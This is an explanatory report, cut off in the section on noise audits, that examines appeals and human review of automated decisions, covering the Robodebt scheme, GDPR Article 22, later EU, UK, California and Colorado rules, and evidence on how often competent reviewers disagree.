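# Appeals and second reviews of contested automated decisions

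## What an appeal against an automated decision is for

An appeal is an affected person's request that somebody review a decision and possibly change it. Courts, tax offices, insurers and universities have long heard appeals against decisions that people made. Many such bodies now use software to make or prepare those decisions. Models score loan applications, flag suspected cheating in exams, pick out social media posts for removal and calculate who owes money to a welfare office. Some of the best-known resulting disputes were partly about the lack of any way to object. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm to set final-year grades because the pandemic had stopped students from sitting exams, and officials scrapped the results after protests. One of the key criticisms, according to Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021), was that students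 had no process for appealing. In Houston, a school district ended teachers' contracts based on a statistical performance score, and the score's designer kept its method secret. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, report that the teachers successfully argued in court that they could not meaningfully challenge their dismissal without that information.

In this invented example, an agency relies on a model's output to decide claims for a disability benefit. It refuses 10,000 claims a year, and 1,000 of those claimants appeal. Each refusal is a *first decision*, meaning the decision in dispute, and the term would also apply if an officer had made it. The *second review* is the new look at that decision, whoever or whatever carries it out. When the agency's own staff do it, it is a *reconsideration*. The *participation rate* is the share of adverse decisions that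 people appeal, here 10 per cent. The *reversal rate* is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change, so if they change 400 of the 1,000 refusals, it is 40 per cent. This is not the model's error rate, because nobody has reviewed the other 9,000 refusals, and people who appeal probably differ from people who don't.

Suppose one claimant appeals because the agency's file shows wages from a job she left in March, and her termination letter proves the file wrong. She has found a *correctable error*, a fault that a competent reviewer can demonstrate by checking the decision against an agreed fact, measurement or rule. Another claimant appeals a refusal, writing that back pain keeps him from working. Two experienced assessors read the same medical notes under the same rules and reach different conclusions, and neither has made an identifiable mistake. This is a *reasonable disagreement*.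 How a reviewer handles his case depends on the *standard of review*, the rule that fixes how wrong a first decision must appear before a reviewer may change it. In a *fresh review* (lawyers say "de novo"), the reviewer decides the claim anew and gives the refusal no weight. Under a stricter standard, she would leave a defensible refusal in place.

*Finality* is the point at which the refusal stands even if someone still thinks it is wrong. A *reopening* is an exceptional new look at the case after that point. *Meaningful human review* is review by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to change the result. A review by an officer who has four minutes per file and cannot open the termination letter does not meet this definition.

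### Four purposes, and how they come apart

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends that every agency state publicly what its appeals are for. Its *Agency Appellate Systems* (2020) lists possible objectives, including correcting errors, keeping decisions consistent, alerting the organisation to systemic problems, setting policy, and reducing litigation. The purpose should determine which cases a system hears and how strictly it reviews them, and it gives outsiders a standard for judging the system.

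This list reflects the agency's point of view and leaves out the claimant's own interest in being heard, which theorists of procedure treat as a value in itself. In discussing software that assists judges, *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) separates the instrumental value of contesting a decision (it corrects errors) from its intrinsic value (it respects the person's dignity). The distinction matters in practice because, if accuracy were the only aim, an agency that could find its mistakes more cheaply through audits would have no reason to hear claimants.

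For the benefits agency, an appeal can correct the individual refusal, let the claimant be heard by someone who has to answer her, bring similar cases to similar results, and expose a fault in the model or in the rules around it. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, expect organisations to find blind spots in a model's design by analysing the pattern of disputes.

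A mechanism can do one of these well and fail at another. Suppose 300 of the agency's 400 reversals were needed because the model treats a one-off back payment as regular monthly income. Reviewers notice the error in each file, award the benefit and close the case, so the appeal has worked for those 300 people. But if nobody records the reason for each reversal, the model keeps making the mistake. If the mistake affected even 5 per cent of the 9,000 people who did not appeal, another 450 claimants have been wrongly denied the benefit, more than the 400 who won their appeals.

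Other arrangements fail in different ways. If an agency answered every appeal by running the same file through the same model again, the results would be consistent, but it would confirm every error. If it offered each claimant a long telephone call with a sympathetic officer who had no power to change anything, she could speak but would hardly be heard in the sense that matters to her. The agency could closely check 500 refusals chosen at random and would probably find the back-payment fault, but no claimant would have taken part. If it gave each appeal to a careful reviewer who never compared notes with colleagues, one reviewer might allow 60 per cent of back-pain cases and another 20 per cent, so a claimant's income would depend on who opened her file.

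Something close to the first of these failures happened in Australia, where from 2015 the government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover alleged overpayments of social security. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a judge's account of the scheme and the reforms that followed, explains that the responsible department took a person's income from tax records, averaged it over the fortnights of the period, and compared the average with what the person had reported each fortnight. The comparison was worthless for anyone with irregular work. A hypothetical student who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $500 every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income and received her benefit. The department would raise a debt against her unless she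 could explain the discrepancy to its satisfaction. According to the University of Sydney (2023), the scheme raised 794,000 false and unlawful debts against about 526,000 people.

People could appeal Robodebt debts to a tribunal. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for income averaging and around 114 that accepted it. Appeals clearly corrected some individual debts, but they did little to make decisions consistent, because whether averaging could prove a debt depended on which tribunal member heard the case. They also failed almost completely to expose the fault. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, and the department did not challenge the adverse ones or mention them in later cases. The department continued averaging on the ground that not every member had rejected the practice. In May 2018 an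 official recommendation advised against challenging one ruling because doing so would put the method "squarely into the public arena". By Kyrou's account, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that non-publication had allowed the department to continue.

Robodebt is an extreme case, and better appeals would not have fixed all its problems. The department's in-house lawyers had warned in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, so the officials who went ahead did not lack information. An agency acting in good faith might have changed course after the first few losses. But the purposes of an appeal can conflict even in a better-run system. Kyrou conceded that under the reformed tribunal the department could still have avoided a decisive ruling by offering to settle. A settlement would have satisfied the person with the debt without exposing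 the fault.

### Explanations, advice and earlier checks

Organisations sometimes offer something else instead of an appeal, and the closest substitute is an explanation. Suppose the agency tells the claimant whose wage data was out of date that it would have paid her if her monthly earnings had been $200 lower. Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation* because it describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. It helps her understand the refusal but doesn't reverse it. Moreira and colleagues therefore distinguish explanation, which provides understanding, from contesting, which provides action.

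There is less agreement on whether a person needs an explanation before she can appeal. Moreira and colleagues hold that contesting a decision without one is arbitrary. European data-protection law gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that an explanation may help a person use this right but is not a precondition for it. The answer seems to depend largely on what is wrong with the decision. The claimant with the old wages needs to see only one number in her file, not how the model works. The Houston teachers had no number they could check, so they could not argue their case without knowing the method.

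Even a good explanation of a decision may justify reviewing it without justifying overturning it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision, and they consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, go further, arguing that standard explanation techniques can show that a model errs somewhere among cases similar to a person's, which is weak ground for reversing the decision in that person's case.

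An appeal challenges a past decision, whereas what the technical literature calls *algorithmic recourse* is advice on how to get a better result next time, such as telling an applicant that the screening model will pass her application if she gains one more internship. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that recourse takes the first decision to be valid, while a person who contests it presumes that it may be wrong. Advice to earn less is useless to the claimant whose file shows wages she no longer receives, because she already earns nothing. Huang and Grote add that recourse and appeals call for different facts. Useful advice concerns things a person can change, but the strongest grounds for complaint often concern things she can't, such as race or age, so one message will rarely serve both purposes. "Recourse" is also sometimes used to mean appeal. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons,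 Velloso and Miller, 2021) quotes an Australian government paper in which "recourse mechanisms" means avenues of appeal, nearly the opposite of the technical sense.

Human oversight can also take place before a decision goes out. If an officer at the benefits agency checked each refusal before posting it, the check would cover all 10,000 claimants, including the 9,000 who never appeal. But the officer would be working from much the same file as the model, and wouldn't know that the job ended in March unless he asked. Before Robodebt, Kyrou writes, compliance officers reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies by hand and often sought more information from the recipient and the employer. The automated scheme dropped that step and left recipients to disprove the figure they were given, so mistakes that an officer might once have caught went uncorrected until someone disputed them.

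The last distinction, between contesting a decision and contesting the use of the model, is harder to maintain. Huang and Grote confine contesting to the individual decision. They treat whether an organisation should use a model at all as a separate matter of justification, which requires experts to assess evidence about the model's whole record. Australia's proposed ethics framework of 2019 was broader and would have let people challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". The narrow definition is easier to build a procedure around, and the benefits agency could not sensibly retry its choice of model in 1,000 separate appeals. Yet the Robodebt appeals were all against individual decisions, and a defect in the whole method decided many of them.

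### Evidence from sport and from administrative appeals

Lyons and colleagues observed in *Conceptualising Contestability* that little is known about what contesting an algorithmic decision requires. Two older practices can fill part of the gap, and one of them is video review in sport. Tennis, cricket and American football have let players or coaches ask for a review of an official's call, and because each challenge has a recorded outcome, researchers can count how often the call changes. The comparison is limited because sport has agreed rules and short disputes. In tennis, everyone accepts that the question is whether the ball touched the line, and play resumes within minutes. A benefit claim may depend on what "able to work" means, with medical evidence arriving over months while the claimant goes without income. Sport is therefore a better guide to the claimant whose wages were recorded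 wrongly than to the one with back pain, although it also has judgement calls, such as whether a tackle was a foul.

The other practice is the administrative appeal, in which a more senior official or a tribunal reviews a government agency's decision about a visa, a licence or a pension. Its subject matter is much closer to that of contested automated decisions. In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons and colleagues propose the Australian system, refined over some 40 years, as a model for appeals against algorithms. They say its main limit is that it exists to regulate human decision-makers. An Australian who appeals can ask for a statement of reasons that sets out the findings of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasoning. An officer can write such a statement, but an agency that relied on an opaque model may be unable to provide an equivalent.

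A wrong rule in a model also affects every claim it is applied to, whereas a tired officer's misreading affects one file. A tribunal that takes cases one at a time may treat each error caused by the rule as a separate slip. Lyons and colleagues suggest leaving such embedded faults to third-party audits. They analysed 65 submissions on the Australian framework and found that respondents expected contesting an algorithm's decision to need the same processes as contesting a human's. Robodebt is a reason to doubt that expectation, because the debts came from software and the tribunal had been built to review officials.

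## Finding out which reviews the law requires

No general rule entitles everyone to appeal a decision made by software. A person's right to a second review depends on where she is, who made the first decision and how large a part the software played in it. A lawyer would first ask whether the decision had serious effects and was automated enough for a statute to cover it. The lawyer would then ask what the organisation must offer, which could be reasons, a human reviewer, a chance to respond or a changed result.

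In a hypothetical case, a woman applies online for a loan of 5,000 euros. A model scores her application 41 out of 100 and recommends refusal. An employee looks at the score for twenty seconds and clicks "confirm", as he does with nearly every recommendation. She then gets a refusal letter that mentions the lender's internal criteria.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since May 2018. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone.

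The refused loan is serious enough, because the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. Refusing a social benefit counts as a legal effect. Most online advertising does not affect people seriously enough to qualify.

The word "solely" is harder to apply, because an employee did click. The EU data-protection authorities' 2017 guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review", so a click after twenty seconds leaves the decision within Article 22. If the employee had read the applicant's bank statements and treated the score as one factor among several, Article 22 probably wouldn't apply, and the applicant would have no right under it to ask for a human review afterwards. A lender can therefore avoid the duty to offer that review by having an employee properly assess the application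 before the decision. This may be a fair trade for most applicants, but it doesn't help one whose file contains a mistake.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score (C-634/21). A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. Had the court agreed, the bureau could have avoided the rule, and the bank could not have explained the decision because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. If the invented lender had bought its score from a bureau, the applicant might have had a claim against both the lender and the bureau.

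The safeguards she can then demand depend on why the law allowed the automated decision. Under the 2017 guidelines, Article 22 prohibits such decisions whether or not anyone objects. Rijo reports that the European Commission later tried to change this reading. The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that fits none of these exceptions can't make its decision lawful by offering an appeal. If it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A public body usually relies on legal authorisation, in which case the safeguards come from the authorising law, and a claimant refused a benefit by a model would have to look for them there.

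Article 22 does not specify how thorough the human's work must be. *Approaches adopted to the “right to contest” AI decisions* (Svetlichnaya, 2025) describes how the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises EU institutions on privacy, tried to fill this gap in a 2021 opinion on consumer credit. The Supervisor wrote that a reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. Svetlichnaya objects that the Supervisor gave no criteria for either authority or capability. Article 22 also does not guarantee a different result, so a reviewer who considers everything and refuses the loan again has complied.

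The duty to explain comes from other articles of the GDPR, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025 (C-203/22), in a case where a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A formula alone is not enough, but a counterfactual explanation may be. The invented lender's "internal criteria" would not meet this requirement. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The court also treated the explanation as a means of using the right to contest, which gives some support to the view that people can hardly appeal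 a decision without being given reasons for it.

### Other European rules

Several newer European laws cover people whom Article 22 misses, each in a single field. The Digital Services Act, for example, regulates online platforms. If a platform removes a user's post or suspends their account, Article 20 of the Act gives the user six months to complain through a free internal system. This right applies whether software or a moderator made the first decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are handled, and the platform may not decide them by automated means alone. The platform must reverse a decision that the complaint shows was unfounded. Article 21 also lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body, which should normally rule within 90 days but cannot bind the platform. Smaller platforms are mostly exempt.

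The Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers decisions that an automated system took or supported, so it still applies when an employee made the final decision with the system's help. The worker can ask for an explanation and then for a review, and the platform must give a reasoned written answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, pay compensation. A human must make the most serious decisions, which are whether to restrict, suspend or end an account.

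The EU weakened its wording on contesting automated consumer credit decisions. The Commission's proposal gave applicants an express right to contest an automated assessment of their creditworthiness. Svetlichnaya points out that the directive adopted in October 2023 changed this to a right to "request a review", although the lender must still tell applicants about the automated processing and how to contest the decision. The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation, made a similar change to its convention on AI. An early draft required an effective possibility of challenging decisions. Under the final text, states are to provide "accessible and effective remedies" against human-rights violations, and enough information for people to contest decisions that an AI system made or substantially informed.

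Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation but not to a review or a new decision. The right applies when an organisation has based a decision that seriously affects them on the output of a high-risk system, a class that includes tools for hiring and credit scoring. The organisation must then explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took a real part.

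It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027, the date given in a National Law Review note on automated decisions. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties but relies on that chapter's definition of high-risk, so anyone who invokes it before December 2027 will probably face a dispute over whether it applies yet.

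### When the human review is nominal or missing

The best test of the word "solely" came in April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola. Uber had deactivated several of the drivers after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and it argued that members of a specialist team had made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this argument, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. The burden of proof fell on Uber, which alone knew what its staff had done with each file. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain how it used earnings profiles and fraud-probability scores in automated decisions about drivers.

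In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. CNIL, the French authority that cooperated on the case, gives the ground in *Automated decisions* (2026) as the "complete absence of human intervention", though commentators often treat the fine as another case of rubber-stamping. The finding covered temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," said the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The authority also found that Uber had not properly told drivers that software was making the decisions, as IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports, so they had little idea that there was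 anything to contest under Article 22.

Uber disputes much of this and has said it will appeal. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivation, and that the fine is disproportionate because low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. The appeal may settle the factual question of whether Uber automated permanent deactivation. Its argument that suspensions were brief is weaker, because a driver who cannot log in earns nothing that day.

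So the 2023 rulings are the better authority on how much a reviewer must do, and the fine mainly shows what it can cost to have no reviewer. An organisation that wants to rely on human involvement should record what the reviewer looked at and how often she departed from the system's recommendation, whereas the invented lender could show only that its reviewer spent twenty seconds and clicked.

### The United Kingdom after 2025

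Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. The definition of a covered decision changed little. The decision must be significant and made without meaningful human involvement. Organisations must consider how far profiling produced the result when they judge whether human involvement was meaningful. Ministers can refine the test by regulation, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, advises organisations on meeting it.

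The larger change is that a British lender no longer needs to fit the contract, legal or consent exception before it automates a refusal, unless it uses specially protected data such as health or ethnicity. It must instead provide safeguards: information about the decision, a way to make representations, human intervention on request, and a way to contest the result. Once the letter has arrived, the woman refused a loan is therefore in much the same position in London as in Paris, but in London she can no longer argue that the lender was not allowed to automate the decision. This makes the appeal the main protection for most kinds of data.

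### California and Colorado

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, but California and Colorado both have rules on automated decisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. The two sets of rules differ most on how much automation a decision must involve to be covered.

California's rules fall under its consumer privacy act and cover only larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. They apply to a tool that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The twenty-second click would almost certainly fail this test, so the tool would count. The loan may still not be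 covered, because the privacy act exempts much of the data that federal financial-privacy law governs. The click would matter more if she had applied to rent a flat. When the rules apply, the business must either let people opt out of the automated process in favour of an alternative or provide an appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. There are exceptions, including one for certain hiring and admissions tools that work as intended without unlawful discrimination.

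Colorado's test is instead whether the tool "materially influences" a decision about matters such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance or health care. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains that the statute has no general exception for human review, even by a conscientious employee, and that a score is enough if it is more than a trivial factor in the outcome. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), the adopted rules cover a manager who reviews an AI ranking and mostly interviews the candidates at the top. The statute lists public benefits among its subjects, but the state's law department has said that it does not apply to state and local governments, as Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports. A state benefits agency would therefore not be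 covered.

The company must send a disclosure within 30 days of an adverse decision. The person may then correct wrong personal data, though not opinions, predictions or scores, and may request meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute's standards for the reviewer are far more specific than anything in Article 22. As Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* summarises them, the reviewer should be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, have enough information to understand the output, and not default to it.

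How much review people get will depend on what counts as "commercially reasonable". The adopted rules, as described in National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), weigh potential harm against cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff, and a company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence. An earlier draft from August, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required an acknowledgement within 10 days and a reasoned answer within 45, with the adverse outcome suspended in the meantime where possible. Under that draft, review was presumed reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need.

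The draft also contained an example that shows how little a lawful review could involve. A shop's software refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer checks that the software worked as designed, sees that her credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. This review would catch a malfunction but not a wrong entry in her credit file. In a contrasting example, a landlord's model has counted rental violations against a tenant even though an investigation had cleared her of them. The reviewer must consider her evidence because the model never had it.

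The Department revised the human-review duties in October, so the August figures are not a guide to the final text. Business groups still objected. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the Department had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, and asked for at least twelve months after publication before the duties applied.

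The Department adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, but they become final only 20 days after publication. Enforcement may start even later because the AI company xAI has challenged the statute in federal court. The company has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to move for an injunction. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that a court order bars the state's attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after the court decides that motion.

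The table compares the main rules. The time column gives the most useful fixed limit in each, which sometimes applies to the notice rather than the review.

| Rule | Trigger | Reviewer | Time limit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A human at the organisation | One month to answer a request, extendable by two | Human intervention, a chance to respond and to contest |
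| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | Platform restricts a user's content or account, with or without automation | Platform under qualified staff, then a certified outside body | Six months to complain; outside body normally rules in 90 days | Reversal if the decision was unfounded; outside ruling not binding |
| Platform Work Directive | Automated system took or supported a decision about a platform worker | A human at the platform | Two weeks to answer | Correction or compensation if the decision infringed rights |
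| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision with serious effects based on a high-risk system's output | None | None fixed | Explanation only |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A human at the organisation | None fixed in these articles | Information, representations, human intervention, a way to contest |
| California | Tool substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | A human who can overturn the result, if the business offers appeals | Notice at or before data collection | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |
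| Colorado | Tool materially influences a consequential decision with an adverse outcome | Trained person who can override the result | Disclosure within 30 days of the decision | Data correction; review where commercially reasonable |

### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

All but one of these rules assume that a person can legitimately ask for a human to be involved. Many governments agree, at least in principle. *The right to human decision* finds endorsements from the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States, among others. It distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human, a right to opt out of AI in favour of a human, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions. The GDPR contains the right to contest. California lets businesses offer an opt-out instead, and the Platform Work Directive comes close to exclusion by requiring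 that a human decide whether to close an account. These rights need separate justifications because they require organisations to give up very different things.

The practical argument for a human reviewer is that a person can ask for information the model didn't have, such as the benefit claimant's termination letter. Another argument, based on respect, is that a serious decision should come from someone who can answer for it, and Metikoš and van Domselaar's point about the intrinsic value of contesting a decision applies even when the outcome stays the same. The rule-of-law argument is that people could challenge important decisions before organisations automated them, and automation is a poor reason to take that ability away.

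Critics reply that humans are often inconsistent and may defer to the machine anyway, in which case the right to human review causes delay and gives false comfort. (Evidence on how well reviewers perform comes later in this report.) Some would spend the money on audits and impact assessments instead, which have dominated American proposals, because an audit can protect people who never complain. Businesses object most strongly to the cost, which is real but depends on how many people appeal. In a hypothetical case where a lender refused 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them appealed and each review took 45 minutes, the reviews would take 750 hours, less than half a year's work for one employee. A review that needs a doctor or an engineer would cost far more.

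The objections apply mainly to opting out and exclusion. An opt-out requires the organisation to run a second process for anyone who prefers it, even if the model is more accurate, and exclusion gives up the model's accuracy for everyone. A right to contest keeps the model in place and involves a human only when someone thinks the model made a mistake. The case for this right requires only that humans sometimes find what the model missed, even if they are no better at making decisions on average. The right also complements audits, which look for faults in the model and would rarely find a mistake in one person's file.

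A harder problem is that decisions are becoming difficult to label as "human" or "AI". *The right to human decision* argues that the distinction is already unclear and that hybrid decision-makers will blur it further. A reviewer may read a summary that one model wrote, check it against a score from another, and draft her reasons with a third. Colorado's August draft tried to preserve the distinction by barring covered automated tools from assisting in the review. This keeps the reviewer's judgement separate from the disputed system, but it also prevents her from using a tool that might have found the error.

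## Telling a correctable error from a reasonable disagreement

A reviewer can disagree with a first decision that contains no mistake. Suppose the benefits agency reverses its refusals of two claimants, the woman with the outdated wages and the man with back pain, merely because a reviewer disagreed. The agency corrects an error in her case, but in his it may only replace one opinion with another.

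### Sorting the dispute

The agency can separate such cases by asking five questions about each appeal, in this order.

1. Are the facts wrong or incomplete? The old wages belong here. The reviewer compares the file with the termination letter, and that normally settles the matter. If two records conflict and nothing else decides between them, she has to judge which is more credible, and the dispute moves to question 4.
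2. Did the agency measure something badly? Accurate records can still produce a wrong figure, as they did when Robodebt averaged people's incomes. A reviewer can settle this kind of dispute if she has a better measurement, such as the payslips.
3. Did the agency misapply a rule? The model's treatment of back payments as monthly income is an example. The reviewer can settle this kind of dispute by reading the rule, and she should report the fault as well as correct the file.
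4. Does the rule call for judgement? Whether back pain makes someone "unable to work" is a question of this kind. A reviewer can establish whether the assessor considered the evidence and reached a conclusion that a competent assessor could reach. She can't show that one defensible answer is the correct one.
5. Does the claimant object to the rule itself? He may accept that his savings are $50 over the limit and think the limit too low. A reviewer of individual claims usually has no power to change it, so she can only explain it and pass the complaint to whoever does. If he argues that the limit breaks a higher law, a court or tribunal can treat that as a misapplied rule.

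A missing document can make a dispute look like a matter of judgement. If a hospital never sent a back-pain claimant's scan, the agency should get the scan before asking a second assessor for an opinion. One appeal can also raise several questions. Correcting a claimant's wages may bring her under the income limit but leave her medical claim in dispute.

Software makes errors harder to tell from reasonable disagreements because it turns judgements into numbers. A reviewer at a hypothetical lender can check whether the model had a loan applicant's correct income and whether the software calculated her score of 41 as designed. But someone at the lender chose the cutoff for refusing loans, and recalculating her score does not test that choice.

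### When a disagreeing reviewer is probably right

For disputes that do have a right answer, a short calculation shows how much a reviewer's disagreement should count. Suppose every case should end in either a grant or a refusal. On disputed cases, the first decision is right with probability *p*, and an independent reviewer is right with probability *q*. With only two possible results, they disagree when exactly one of them is right. The probability that only the reviewer is right is *q*(1 − *p*), and the probability that only the first decision is right is *p*(1 − *q*). So when they disagree, the probability that the reviewer is right is:

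*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

The table applies the formula to 1,000 invented cases.

| First decision right (*p*) | Reviewer right (*q*) | Only the reviewer is right | Only the first decision is right | Chance that a disagreeing reviewer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 160 cases | 160 cases | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 190 cases | 40 cases | 83% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 45 cases | 95 cases | 32% |

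When a reviewer disagrees with a first decision, she is more likely to be right than wrong only if she is more accurate than the first decisions are. In the last row, a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time and could overturn whatever she disagreed with would correct 45 wrong decisions and overturn 95 right ones.

The value of *p* should be the model's accuracy on appealed cases, which can differ from its overall accuracy. If the agency's model is right about 95 per cent of its 10,000 refusals, 500 people were wrongly refused. If 300 of them appeal, along with 700 people the model rightly refused, *p* among the 1,000 appeals is only 0.70. A reviewer with *q* of 0.90 would then be right in 79 per cent of her disagreements with the model, compared with 32 per cent if *p* were 0.95. Appeals become more useful when people with good grounds are more likely to make them.

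New evidence helps by raising *q*. A reviewer who reads the same file as the first decision-maker, with the same training, will probably be about as accurate, and the first row shows that when they disagree, she is then as likely to be wrong as right. If she also has the termination letter, she can catch a mistake that nobody could have found in the original file. This is a reason to ask claimants for documents before paying for another opinion. The evidence has to be relevant and reliable, and claimants will send whatever supports them.

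The formula also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to those in the first decision, which is unlikely if both relied on the same data. It needs adjusting when there are more than two possible results, because two people who set different payment amounts may both be wrong. It fails where there is no agreed right answer. If competent assessors could either grant or refuse the back-pain claim, *p* and *q* don't measure anything, and a reviewer's "90 per cent accuracy" would only mean that she usually agrees with whoever measured it.

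### How often competent reviewers disagree

The cleanest way to measure disagreement is to have separate people decide the same case without seeing each other's answers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has done this twice with submitted papers. In 2014 its organisers randomly chose about 10 per cent of 1,678 submissions and sent each to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9 per cent. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

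The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, after the conference had grown more than fivefold. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 per cent. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1 per cent. The reviewers did better than chance, but 50.6 per cent of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. The overall disagreement rate is lower because it includes the many weak papers that both committees rejected. Appeals probably include a higher share of borderline cases than an agency's whole caseload, so its reviewers may disagree more often on appeals than on claims in general.

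The organisers then showed the senior reviewers the other committee's reasoning and asked what had happened. In 48 per cent of the responses, the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. The reviewer stood by the original decision in 45 per cent and thought the other committee was right in only 7 per cent. The survey covered fewer than half of the disputed papers, and people may be slow to admit mistakes, so 7 per cent probably understates the share of correctable errors. In some cases, one committee found a faulty proof or a close earlier paper that the other had missed. The organisers also rejected four papers for a "fatal flaw" although one committee had accepted them. In two more cases, the committees could not agree on whether a flaw was fatal.

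Most of the inconsistency seems to come from differences of opinion about particular papers. Cortes and Lawrence used the 2014 scores to estimate how generous each reviewer generally was, then removed that effect. About half of the remaining variation reflected views of a paper that reviewers shared, and the other half was specific to individual reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence also caution against treating consistency as proof of correctness, since two committees that chose papers by counting references would make the same bad choices.

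Companies can run a similar experiment, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call a *noise audit*. "Noise" is their word for unwanted variation between judgements that ought to match. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes an audit at an insurance company. The company wrote realistic, routine cases, and about 50 specialists each priced the same case. The audit measured the gap between two randomly chosen specialists' prices as a share of their average. If one quoted $10,000 and another $17,600, for example, the gap would be 55 per cent.

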